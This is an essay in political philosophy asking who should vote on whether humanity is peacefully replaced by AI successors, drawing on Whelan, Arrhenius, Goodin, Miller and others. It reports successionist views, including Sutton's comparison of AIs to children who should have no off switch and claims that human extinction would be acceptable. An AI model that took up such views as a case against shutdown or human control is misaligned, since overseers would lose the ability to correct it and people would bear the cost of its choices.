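# Who Should Vote on Replacing Humanity with AI? The Democratic Boundary Problem

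## What the vote would decide and why its membership is disputed

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who should take part in a democratic decision. Political theorists call those entitled to take part the demos, and they have argued over its limits mostly in debates about borders, migration and the voting age. The problem takes an extreme form when the decision is whether to continue humanity or let AI successors replace it peacefully, a choice some technologists have begun to discuss in public.

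Replacement means that AI successors take humanity's place and no human beings remain. AI successors are the AI beings that would exist after replacement and because of it, so the term excludes any AI systems already running when people vote. Replacement could happen without violence if, for instance, people lived out their lives, had no children, and left the world to machines. A violent replacement would raise a different question, whether any majority may authorise killing, and changing who can vote would do little to answer it.

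Handover is a separate proposal in which humanity passes the direction of its future to AI systems. People live on as what *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) calls the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer. A contributor to the newsletter of the research group Forethought favours handover on the ground that AIs are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people. Someone can favour handover and still want humanity to last as long as possible.

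### Who welcomes replacement and who rejects it

In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is then no longer needed. Ginevra Davis quotes the message in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026), where she writes that humans exist as an intermediary step and that their purpose may be to create their successors.

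On 5 October 2026 Musk returned to the image, this time approvingly, writing on X that "Propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile P. Torres collects the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that the industry is building a successor species.

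The post does not quite support that reading, because Musk named a condition under which humanity would have succeeded but left open whether any people would still be around. Two months later, in an interview for Tablet magazine (translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026), he still thought that humans might turn out to be only a bootloader, but he sided with "Team Human" and described the ideal superintelligence as one that looks after humanity. He is therefore a doubtful example of someone who welcomes replacement.

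The journalist Sigal Samuel describes a subculture of "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). They regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir", think AIs could become people's moral superiors, and conclude that humans should hand the world over to AIs, "even if that means we go extinct". Samuel met them at an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", which the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because the AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

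Faggella argues that consciousness, the capacity for experience, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it for now. If AI could carry it much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he sees no good reason for people to stand in its way. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, expressed a similar view to Musk at a birthday party in 2015. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose account appears in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Page said digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, has compared AIs to children, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he was asked whether he could be at peace with AIs wiping humanity out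 and answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

The cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, attaches the condition that the successors be conscious, which gives his conversation with Faggella its title, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. If they felt nothing, the flame would go out, and Faggella's argument would fail on its own terms.

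It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. In May 2026 the statistician Olle Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, called successionism a minority view and assumed that nearly everyone else would prefer humanity to survive. Samuel agrees that most people would find it repugnant but warns that it is gaining influence, since some of its sympathisers have money, laboratories and friends in government. The two assessments are compatible, but the evidence that successionism is gaining influence is mostly anecdotal. It comes from one symposium, some social media posts and a handful of interviews, though some of the people in question build AI systems.

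*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of successionism. People who develop a technology that they think could be catastrophic look for ways to ease the tension. Some come to see replacement as good news, though it is more common to think that it is better for the good guys to build the technology first. This explanation leaves open whether successionism is right. Samuel argues against it, saying that things have value to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans have value to humans. A successionist can reply that the successors would also be someone to whom things have value.

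In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the label because many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism only because they want the successors to be human beings who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds, rather than machines built from scratch. Torres counts both camps as pro-extinctionist if they expect the biological species to disappear. Some who look forward to posthumans say that ordinary people could live on beside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it implausible, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, who would keep consuming resources that posthumans could use for other things. If Torres is right, a ballot that offered coexistence would in practice offer delayed replacement. But the prediction assumes that the new beings would not care about the old ones, and researchers on AI alignment,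 the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend, are still trying to find out whether engineers can build such care into an AI. Replacement is also harder to define for uploaded people than for machines built from scratch, since philosophers disagree about whether an uploaded mind would be a human being.

Public opinion, as far as it has been measured, is strongly against the futures that AI developers describe as success. Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 people, a representative sample of American adults, about several of these futures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. People are still alive in all of these futures, so the poll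 measures attitudes to handover and automation, not to human extinction. Respondents who dislike the idea of AI rule would presumably dislike the idea of AI replacing humanity even more, but that is an inference. Torres writes that roughly all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want digital beings to take over, but this is rhetoric and can't substitute for a survey outside the United States.

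### Calls for consent and for democratic control

If most people object, the obvious demand is that they be consulted. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports the argument that developing superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity would be an impermissible imposition. One of the works Rost cites for this argument is *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), which Rost lists in a 2025 version subtitled "ASI [artificial superintelligence] without humanity's consent is theft". Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people and instead develop powerful tools that people can trust. Rost also records that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, and that Britain's House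 of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

Häggström reaches a similar position from concerns about AI safety. He writes that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, developers should not proceed until humanity had thought the matter through in a way that respects democracy and everyone's right not to have their life suddenly uprooted without their consent. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come into a handover at all, and the question applies at least as strongly to replacement.

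Consent and democracy are different demands, and Häggström calls for both in the same sentence. If consent means the agreement of each person, a single objector can block the decision, whereas a majority vote binds objectors to the result. This difference is tolerable for most public decisions because the losers can campaign to reverse the outcome later. Replacement would remove that chance, at least for them, which makes it harder to treat the call for consent as just another way of calling for an election.

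On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

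In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) wrote of the race to build machines that can do people's work, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance". Building such machines stops well short of replacement as defined above, but the complaint applies to replacement too. Lovely thinks a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all. Companies ask the public narrower questions. When Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project convened around 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude, participants could say how they would change the system but had no say in whether it should exist.

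Lovely's account also shows what Amodei means by democracy. In September 2026, Amodei told CBS that he could imagine some kind of oversight or joint governance by a combination of democratically elected governments, which would take years to arrange. He would not hand the technology to one government, because one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. Lovely takes this as a sign that Amodei treats democratic control as a pleasant extra for later, while expecting powerful AI perhaps as soon as next year. That criticism of the timing has some force. But Amodei's reluctance about a single government also bears on who should vote, because a government answers to its own voters and the technology would affect people far beyond them.

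Lovely then asked Amodei whether the American public, or the public of any country, would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, and whether any public would permit AI systems to start improving themselves, through a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. The electorate changes between these questions, though Lovely does not remark on it. Lovely expects the answer to be no every time, and if every possible electorate would give the same answer, the choice of electorate hardly matters. It matters when some of the groups claiming a vote would answer differently. AI successors are the obvious candidates, because they would owe their existence to a yes vote.

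No government or international body has scheduled a vote on replacement. AI companies decide what to build, and governments decide what to permit, often by doing nothing. The House of Lords debate took place in the unelected chamber of one country's parliament. A demos that nobody has chosen is therefore making a decision about humanity's future by default.

### The boundary problem, from Stockholm to replacement

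Any body that called a vote would have to decide who could take part. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius explains why this choice affects whether the decision is democratic. It is not enough for a group to use a democratic method. "The group also has to be the right one", and theorists have found it surprisingly difficult to state what makes a group right.

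Arrhenius's everyday example is a local referendum in Stockholm on congestion charges, which are fees for driving in a city's crowded streets. Only residents of the city could vote, but many argued that people who regularly commuted in from the surrounding suburbs should have had a vote too. Someone who lives in the centre and walks to work gets emptier streets without paying, while someone who drives in from a suburb pays the charge repeatedly. Commuters could object to their exclusion even if there was no fraud or miscount, so a recount would not resolve their complaint.

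The commuters' case rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to those the decision binds. Either principle could also be applied to replacing humanity with AI, although Arrhenius's own examples concern cities, states and migrants, and he does not himself extend the problem to AI successors.

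The Stockholm example only partly fits a vote on replacing humanity. Every commuter in that dispute already existed and was capable of voting, and a city can drop a charge it regrets. Some of those who may have a claim to vote on replacement do not exist yet, and the result will help determine which of them ever do. Arrhenius notes that future generations are likely to be as politically competent as present people but cannot take part because they are "simply not around". He mentions proxies as a way of representing them, as well as children and animals.

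There are four competing answers to who should vote. The most familiar is all living adults, as in ordinary elections but worldwide. The vote would have to be worldwide because a national vote on replacement would let the citizens of one country end the existence of everyone else. Even this would leave out children, who on average would have the most years left to live.

A wider membership would include everyone the decision affects, which clearly means children and perhaps animals. Who else it includes depends on what counts as being affected, and on some readings it fully includes the remaining two candidates.

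The third group is future people, the human beings who would be born if humanity continued. They could take part only through a trustee, someone who exercises a share of power for an individual who cannot. Depending on the vote, there could be a great many of them or none.

The last candidates for membership are AI beings, who fall into two groups with rather different claims. Existing AI beings are systems already running when the vote takes place, and some of them could fill in a ballot without help. AI successors would exist only if replacement went ahead. People disagree about whether either group has interests that a vote ought to count, and 72% of Blue Rose's respondents oppose legal rights for AI.

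## Whether a vote can settle who may vote

The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that an earlier vote on who should take part cannot settle the question.

### Whelan's regress and Dahl's conclusion

Suppose a world assembly wants to hold a vote on replacing humanity with AI. The list of voters could decide the result, so the assembly wants to choose the list democratically too. It calls a preliminary vote on whether living adults should vote alone or alongside trustees for future people and some AI systems. But the preliminary vote also needs a list of voters, and if the assembly admits only living adults, it has assumed an answer to the question being voted on. It could hold another vote on who may take part in the preliminary vote, but that vote would need its own list, and so on. Wherever the assembly stops, it must hold the earliest vote among a group that no vote authorised.

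Whelan directed this argument at the all-affected principle. Before the people whom a decision affects can vote on it, somebody has to decide who they are. If that decision must also be democratic, Whelan wrote in a passage that Arrhenius quotes, the result is "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle boundary disputes, since democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and presupposes that the group exists. He thought admitting this might usefully moderate the claims of people who call democracy the only source of legitimate government.

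The democratic theorist Robert Dahl reached a similar conclusion in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He thought nobody could determine the proper unit of democracy, meaning both the people who decide and the range of matters they decide, from within democratic theory, which on this problem "cannot take us very far". Dahl went further than Whelan in one respect, because he doubted that even reasoning from democratic principles, rather than just a procedure, would give a definite answer.

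More than one possible electorate may vote for its own membership. Imagine a world with five living people and six trustees for future people. If only the living vote, they might decide by four to one to keep the trustees out. If all eleven vote, the six trustees and their one living ally win by seven to four and keep the trustees in. Each electorate has a majority in favour of its own membership, and majority rule cannot determine which of them should have voted.

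David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, writes that a bounded democracy apparently cannot be "democratic all the way down". He describes two reactions among philosophers who think the boundary problem has no solution. The conservative reaction is to keep existing units, mainly nation-states, on the ground that any new boundary would be just as arbitrary. The radical reaction is to leave every boundary open to challenge from the people it excludes. Neither helps much in deciding whether to replace humanity with AI, because no existing electorate covers the world, and most of those with a possible claim to join one, the unborn and the AI successors, do not yet exist to challenge their exclusion.

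### Arrhenius on ideals and methods

Arrhenius answers Whelan by distinguishing two senses of democracy. It can be a normative ideal, a goal to strive for, such as a fair distribution of power. It can also be a decision method, a practical procedure that people adopt because it brings them closer to some goal. He draws a comparison with utilitarianism. A utilitarian who tried to calculate everyone's well-being before every action would often get the sums wrong, and would do better to follow rules such as keeping promises. Utilitarianism is therefore a poor decision method, but maximising well-being could still be the right goal.

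If democracy is a method, the ideal that justified adopting it also settles who should vote. A utilitarian would give votes to whichever group would produce the most well-being. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls would choose the arrangement that best protected basic liberties, equal opportunity and the worst-off. Whelan's complaint therefore fails, because this view doesn't require the method to choose its own voters.

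This answer is not very comforting when applied to replacement. A utilitarian who shared Faggella's hopes for AI bliss would pick the electorate most likely to vote for replacement, while one who expected the successors to feel nothing would pick the electorate most likely to vote against it. Either way, the organiser has decided the question before anyone votes, and people who hold a different moral theory have no reason to accept the result.

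Arrhenius prefers to treat democracy as an ideal, and he thinks Whelan begs the question against this view by assuming that only an earlier vote can identify the people a decision affects. He argues that identifying them is "an epistemic question", a matter of finding out what is true. It takes a theory of which effects on a life are important enough to give someone a say, and evidence about what each option would do. He points out that no utilitarian has suggested using the utilitarian principle to determine what well-being is. He adds that if nobody could justifiably apply a principle without first winning a democratic vote for it, every introduction of democracy into an undemocratic country would be unjustified.

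This seems a good answer to the charge of logical impossibility. People can be right or wrong about whom a decision affects, and an argument about it can end without a vote. Arrhenius also accepts that any real procedure will only approximate the ideal. The ideal can still be useful, just as a definition of "tall person" is useful even though nobody can measure height exactly.

Replacement raises a different problem for this answer. In the Stockholm dispute, records of who drove into the city and how much they paid would largely show who had something at stake. In a vote on replacement, evidence could show how long and how well living people would go on living, but not whether someone who is never born has lost anything. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, an early draft of the argument, Arrhenius (2004) noted that nobody can tell whether an institution is democratic enough without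 knowing what interests people have. For AI systems, there is not yet an accepted test of whether they have interests at all.

Tom Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that standards like the all-affected principle make the puzzle worse. Even if everyone accepted the correct standard, someone would still have to apply it and rule on the hard cases. That is a political act, so it raises again the question of who appointed that person. Arrhenius could correctly reply that an official's lack of authority does not make the standard false, but a vote on replacement would need both a correct standard and the authority to bind people who disagree.

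Another of Arrhenius's arguments makes the regress look less worrying. He imagines three people choosing between two outcomes. Outcome A gives one unit of benefit to the first two people, and outcome B gives one unit to the third. If someone proposed a further vote on how the first person should vote, the result would still be either A or B, so each person would have as much at stake as before and deserve the same influence.

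Something similar should hold for a vote on membership, at least if people care about membership only because it may change the result. The individuals with a claim to vote on membership would then be the same ones who have a claim to vote on replacement. A preliminary vote on membership would not settle any disputes about who they are, since anyone unsure whether AI successors belong in the main vote would be just as unsure whether they belong in the preliminary one.

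### Why including everyone does not end the regress

Arrhenius argues that the regress does not automatically lead to a vote by everyone, though that would be a natural place to stop because nobody would be left out to complain. Nothing guarantees that each step back brings in more people until the whole world is included. The voters who choose the electorate could be the same group as the electorate, or a smaller one. Somebody could insist on starting with everyone, but that would be a decision reached by argument, which Whelan's regress was supposed to rule out.

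In a vote on replacement, it is also unclear who "everyone" is. Organisers of a world referendum on carbon taxes could define "everyone" as all living people and meet fairly little objection. Here, a proposal to include everyone leaves the dispute unresolved, because people disagree about whether the unborn and AI beings count as part of everyone. A complete register would be impossible even in principle, because no single future would contain both the AI successors and most of the unborn.

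Arrhenius does see a use for a different vote, on what should count as being "relevantly affected". Reasonable people will disagree about this, and they could vote on a definition and then apply it to every later decision. Intuitively, he says, this vote should include everyone. He concedes that this is impossible in practice and offers it as an ideal to approximate, like the hypothetical agreements that Hobbes, Locke and Rawls used to justify political arrangements. The proposal is in slight tension with his claim that the matter is one of truth and not of opinion. They are consistent if the vote is a way for people who disagree to settle on a working definition, which could still be mistaken.

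If people adopted a general definition for all kinds of decisions, from road tolls to nuclear plants, before anyone had replacement in mind, they would have little reason to favour one side. People who drafted one on the eve of a vote on replacement would know which side each wording favoured. For example, a clause counting only human interests as affected would exclude AI beings without anyone having to argue that they have no interests.

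### Tännsjö's founders

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts Arrhenius's reply to Whelan but thinks a democratic procedure can also settle the boundary. He proposes that fifteen people, picked at random, choose some "founding mothers and fathers" by majority vote, perhaps after repeating the selection a few times. The founders then write a constitution that defines who belongs to the demos. Tännsjö considers the problem solved once they have made a morally correct decision about membership.

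The reasoning depends on what Tännsjö calls the epistemic model of democracy, in which voters look for a correct answer instead of adding up their interests. He thinks decisions about the future generally call for this model. The reasoning starts from a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If a question has a right answer and each voter is more likely than not to find it, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and larger groups are more reliable still. If each of fifteen people independently had a 60% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 79% of the time. The reverse holds when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the fifteen had only a 40% chance, their majority would be right about 21% of the time, and a larger group would do worse.

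Tännsjö does not say from which population to draw the fifteen. A lottery among living adults leaves out everyone else, so the boundary problem seems to recur in deciding who enters the lottery. Tännsjö can answer this objection because the fifteen do not need a democratic mandate in his scheme. They only need to be good at finding the correct membership, and a doctor's diagnosis can be right even if the patient had no part in choosing the doctor.

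That answer depends entirely on their reliability, which is doubtful when the question is replacement. The fifteen would all be human and would share whatever prejudice humans have in favour of their own kind, so their errors would not be independent. If that prejudice pushed each person's chance of being right below a half, repeating the draw and adding members would make the error more certain. Nobody could check the result afterwards either, because philosophers who disagree about whether AI beings have interests would also disagree about whether the founders had got it right.

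### Whether living people could draw the boundary fairly

If interested parties should not judge their own case, living people seem badly placed to decide who else may vote. Tomer Perry says in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* that current voters cannot have the power to decide whether nonvoters may vote, because the decision so plainly concerns the nonvoters. He wants a separate procedure for drawing boundaries, possibly with different participants.

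One counterexample is the Swiss referendum of 7 February 1971, in which an all-male electorate voted 66% in favour of letting women vote in federal elections. Theuns remarks that denying the legitimacy of the old electorate seems to deny the legitimacy of the vote that widened it. He resolves this by judging a reform against what preceded it, so it is a democratic advance if it includes more of the people subject to the law. An unfairly composed electorate can therefore draw a fairer boundary. But people who do not yet exist cannot argue, organise or embarrass voters, as Swiss women could.

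Living people would be tempted to draw the line to suit their aims. Excluding both future people and AI beings would keep all the power with the living and prevent a vastly larger group from outvoting them. But a living person who wanted humanity to continue would do better to admit trustees for future people, who would presumably vote the same way, and exclude AI beings. Someone who welcomed replacement would do better to exclude the trustees and admit AI systems, if they seemed likely to favour it. The preliminary vote would then in effect decide whether to replace humanity. Perry complains that people manipulated the eligibility rules in the referendums on Scottish independence and Brexit to try to get particular results. The incentive to do so would be much greater here.

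Tännsjö warns that if some of the people a decision affects cannot take part, including only the others may bias the decision in their favour, so it might be better to include none of those affected. He does not apply this warning to distant future people, because he denies that political decisions affect them in the ordinary sense. Anyone who thinks that replacement does affect them has to take the warning more seriously. Appointing trustees for future people would only partly solve the problem because, as Tännsjö also notes, future generations cannot hold their representatives responsible.

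Miller offers a different model, based on job candidates. They have a great deal at stake in an appointment and can demand that the selection committee consider them impartially, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. By analogy, future people and AI beings might have a right to fair consideration from whoever draws the boundary, without a right to help draw it. But a selection committee is impartial because its members are not applying for the job, whereas every human being who might draw the boundary has a personal stake in whether humanity is replaced.

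It is hard to find a neutral party to decide who may vote. The companies that build AI systems have money at stake, and judges and legislators have the same interest in the outcome as other humans. Existing AI beings may have interests of their own, and the people who train them can influence what they conclude. A mixed panel of people and AI systems would avoid the worst of this bias, but somebody would have to decide how many seats each side got, which raises the boundary problem again.

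The living may still have to draw a provisional boundary, because they are the ones here to do it. Perry thinks boundaries should be open to revision and cites Stuart White's scheme, in which a petition triggers a citizens' assembly that decides what to put to a referendum. This could work as long as voters reject replacement, because a later demos could admit new members and vote again. But if people voted for replacement and carried it out, no humans would be left to revise the boundary. A body with doubtful authority therefore has a stronger claim to keep the question open than to settle it.

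A successionist will object that this favours one side, since a human electorate could postpone the question forever while AI beings had no vote. The objection has some force for existing AI beings, who might have complaints during the delay. It has less force for AI successors, who would not exist yet.

Settling who the members are would also leave open what they may decide. Miller stresses that a democratic body may decide only certain matters. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not about health services, and that does not obviously make it undemocratic. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* goes further and treats democracy as just one answer to its title question, justified in some circumstances and not in others. Even an electorate that included every rightful member might have no authority to end humanity, just as it would have no authority to order a killing.

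## Being affected and being bound as tests of membership

If people can be right or wrong about who belongs to the demos, there must be some standard for membership. Democratic theorists have mostly argued over two candidates, the all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle. They were thinking of states, borders and power stations, so anyone who wants a verdict on replacing humanity with AI has to derive it from their general arguments.

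### Actual, probable and possible effects

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the all-affected principle to a maxim of Roman private law, that what touches all must have the approval of all. The principle's supporters disagree about how closely a decision has to be connected to an interest. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a complete version has to specify whether it covers the people a decision actually affects, will probably affect, or could possibly affect.

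Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains why giving the vote to the people a decision actually affects leads to paradox. Who is affected often depends on what is decided, so nobody can tell who should have voted until the vote is over. Suppose a town has to put a rubbish dump beside either Anna's house or Ben's. If the dump goes beside Anna's, it affects only her, so only she should have voted, and she would have put it beside Ben's. If it goes beside Ben's, only he should have voted, and he would have put it beside Anna's.

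Probable effects are not a much better test of membership, because the likely result of a vote depends on who may vote. If polls showed that a worldwide electorate would reject replacement by a wide margin, a vote on it would probably change no one's life. Applied strictly, the test could then imply that hardly anyone had a right to take part.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore cover possible effects, and he restated the argument in *Democratically Binding* (2011). Since the result determines whom a vote affects, the electorate has to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, which brings in both Anna and Ben. But somebody chose the options, and a different agenda would have affected different people. So the electorate also has to include everyone whom the options left off the agenda would have affected, and almost anything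 could have been an option. Lagerspetz illustrates this by noting that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another. The town could have given the money for its dump to a clinic in Malawi, so the clinic's patients have an interest in where the rubbish goes.

Goodin accepts the consequence, writing in 2007 that the principle, ideally applied, means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". He concedes that states would resist this, that language barriers might prevent it, and that it might be undesirable while people's sympathies are so narrow. He still thinks practical arrangements should approximate this ideal.

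He also argues that including too many people does no harm. People with no interest in a question would vote at random, their votes would cancel out, and those with something at stake would decide the result. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people whom a decision affects sharing the vote with a million whom it does not. He objects that real voters with nothing at stake follow prejudices and mistaken ideas of their interests, so the million could outvote the thousand. Even random votes would not cancel out exactly. A million of them usually leave a margin of several hundred or more, and a thousand people who all voted the same way would still lose about one time in six.

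Everyone alive has a stake in whether humanity is replaced, while most of the world has none in how a town handles its rubbish, so this dispute matters little for human voters. It would matter if organisers gave votes to AI systems with nothing at stake, because those votes would depend on the systems' training and might all go the same way.

Lagerspetz's deeper objection is that people wanted the all-affected principle in order to draw boundaries between electorates, and on Goodin's reading there would ideally be none. This objection is weaker than usual for replacement, since one can think it reasonable for the whole world to vote on whether humanity continues, even while thinking a global vote on a Swedish dump absurd. But Goodin's argument would also give the world a vote on every research grant, chip factory and data centre that leads towards replacement, and it offers no reason to treat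 the vote on replacement as special.

### Miller's objection and Arrhenius's difference test

David Miller objected in 2009 that the all-affected principle is circular. Suppose group X must choose between two policies, one of which would harm group Y while the other would not affect Y. Miller says we must already know which policy will win to know whether the members of Y should vote. If we instead include everyone who might be affected, the demos expands until it contains every human being.

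Arrhenius replies that Miller is measuring effects against the way things were before the decision. The right comparison is between the options. A person is affected when something is at stake for them, which means that one option is better or worse for them than another. He puts numbers to Miller's case:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 |

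If policy 2 wins, Y's members are no worse off than before, so on Miller's reading the decision did not affect them. On Arrhenius's reading it affected them more than anyone, because they had ten units at stake and X's members had five. Those stakes are the same whichever policy wins, so on his reading everyone can work out who should vote before the vote takes place.

The same table works for replacement. Suppose that one country is able to build AI successors, and that its government promises its own citizens luxurious final decades in return for leaving the world to them. People elsewhere get no such promise and lose the future they expected for their families and nations. With invented numbers:

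| | Citizens of that country | People elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 5 | −10 |
| Continuation | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 |

Compared with the present, a vote to continue humanity changes nothing and so would seem to affect nobody, while a vote for replacement would affect everyone. Miller's reading therefore implies that a referendum that rejected replacement had no rightful voters. On the difference test, the foreigners have ten units at stake before anyone votes and the citizens have five, as in Arrhenius's example. Errors in these numbers would not change who belongs, provided the difference is not zero. How much power each group should have is a separate question.

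The table leaves out future people and AI successors. Each group would exist under only one of the two options, so one cell in its column would have no obvious number, and the test cannot be run until someone decides what to put there.

Lagerspetz thinks it is clear that only harms can create a right to take part in a decision. This restriction would bias a vote on replacing humanity, because everyone who stood to lose could vote, while the right of those who stood to gain would be in doubt. Arrhenius's test avoids this bias. Someone who would gain five units from replacement would miss out on five if humanity continued, so they have the same claim to a vote as someone who would lose five from replacement.

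Arrhenius also argues that avoiding circularity doesn't require including everyone. The electorate can be limited to people with something at stake in the choice at hand, leaving out those who would have had a stake only in some other choice. Or people can have less influence the less likely they are to be affected. The second version suits the way replacement might come about, through a long series of commercial and legal decisions that each made it slightly more likely. If a licence for a new AI system raised the chance of replacement by one percentage point, a person with ten units at stake in replacement would have a tenth of a unit at stake in the licence, and billions of people would have a similarly small claim to influence the decision.

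If only the options on the ballot determine who counts as affected, whoever writes the ballot influences who is entitled to vote. A government could skip the question of whether to replace humanity and ask only whether the transition should take fifty years or a hundred. For many people, the difference between those options would be smaller than the difference between replacement and continuation, and for some the timing would make no difference. Goodin's insistence on counting options left off the agenda is a sensible precaution here, though it seems excessive for a decision about a rubbish dump.

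Either way, the effects must be of the right kind. Arrhenius says that Icelanders should have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but might have some say over the hair spray its teachers use, if the spray damages the ozone layer. He also excludes what theorists call nosy preferences, such as disgust at another person's reading or sex life. The distress may be real, but it gives the disgusted person no right to control what the other does. By the same reasoning, a community that had no children and left its own island to machines might upset people abroad without giving them a claim to vote, as long as the machines stayed there. Replacing humanity as a whole is more like the hair spray case because it would affect people everywhere.

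### Whom a replacement would bind

Lagerspetz connects the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those a decision binds, with the historical struggle for the vote. Olympe de Gouges argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. Miller prefers the all-subjected principle to the all-affected principle in most cases because a government's laws, backed by force, shape people's whole lives by opening some options and closing others. These laws also expose people to domination, and a vote gives some protection against it.

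Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, distinguishes two readings of the principle. On one, people should have a say in a decision if it legally binds them. On the other, they should have a say if the state that implements it can coerce them. The two readings usually give the same people a say, but they differ for a fugitive who still has legal duties to a state that can no longer reach him.

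Suppose a single state carries out the replacement. Its parliament passes an act that licenses the successors and transfers land, ports and power stations to them on a fixed timetable. Residents must obey the act, and the police can enforce it. People in other countries receive no orders, but some decades later the successors are taking over the planet they share. Whether being bound means having a duty to obey or being subject to coercion, the electorate is the population of that state, and the state could end humanity without binding anyone abroad.

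Defenders of the all-subjected principle could try to stretch the idea of being bound. Arrhenius notes that Swedish law binds him to wear a seat belt in a car even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he did so without one. In the same sense, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Goodin and Arrhenius develop the point in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Paul Bowman (2022), using the American conscription act of 1917, which required men aged 21 to 30 to register. One can read the act as imposing a duty only on men of that age in the United States, or as imposing a duty on everybody in the world to register if they are men of that age in the United States.

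If the replacement act applies to everybody in the second way, everybody should vote on it, but by the same reasoning everybody should have voted on American conscription. The principle's defenders reject that reading because it departs so far from existing practice. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this is circular, because the principle's main attraction is supposed to be that it fits existing practice.

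Some laws are meant to bind the whole world. Any state may try a pirate, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids people anywhere to give material support to terrorists. A state replacing humanity might similarly make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to sabotage the successors. Andrić thinks that when a state legislates for everyone, everyone should have a say in that law, though the state can avoid this requirement by not making such laws. Miller doubts that a remote threat of prosecution is the kind of subjection that matters, since it hardly shapes anyone's life. But the threat would no longer be remote if the state sent troops against foreigners who tried to stop the replacement.

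A treaty would extend the duty to more people, but only residents of the countries that ratified it would have to obey the laws that carried it out. Residents of other countries would not, though AI would replace them too. Andrić offers a case that complicates this further. Lazyland adopts a law that applies the traffic rules of another country, Bureaucracia, in Lazyland. The Lazylanders are now legally bound by whatever Bureaucracia decides about speed limits, yet it seems wrong that they should vote in Bureaucracia, since they chose to copy its rules and can stop. If a hundred countries copied one country's replacement act, the legal-duty reading would give their residents a vote in that country. Many people would welcome that result, but the copying would be a strange reason for it, because the residents would have as strong a claim to a vote if their governments had copied nothing.

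A company could make the decision while binding only its employees and customers, and them only through contracts. The state that permits it to operate binds people, but the company's choice to build and release successors is neither a law nor an act of enforcement. This fits Warren's criticism that the all-subjected principle is tidy but loses relevance, because it ignores how markets and foreign decisions affect people's ability to govern themselves. Miller concedes a small version of the problem. If the residents' association where he lives decides to plant trees and repaint buildings, he should be able to take part because its decisions affect him, even though they don't bind him to anything.

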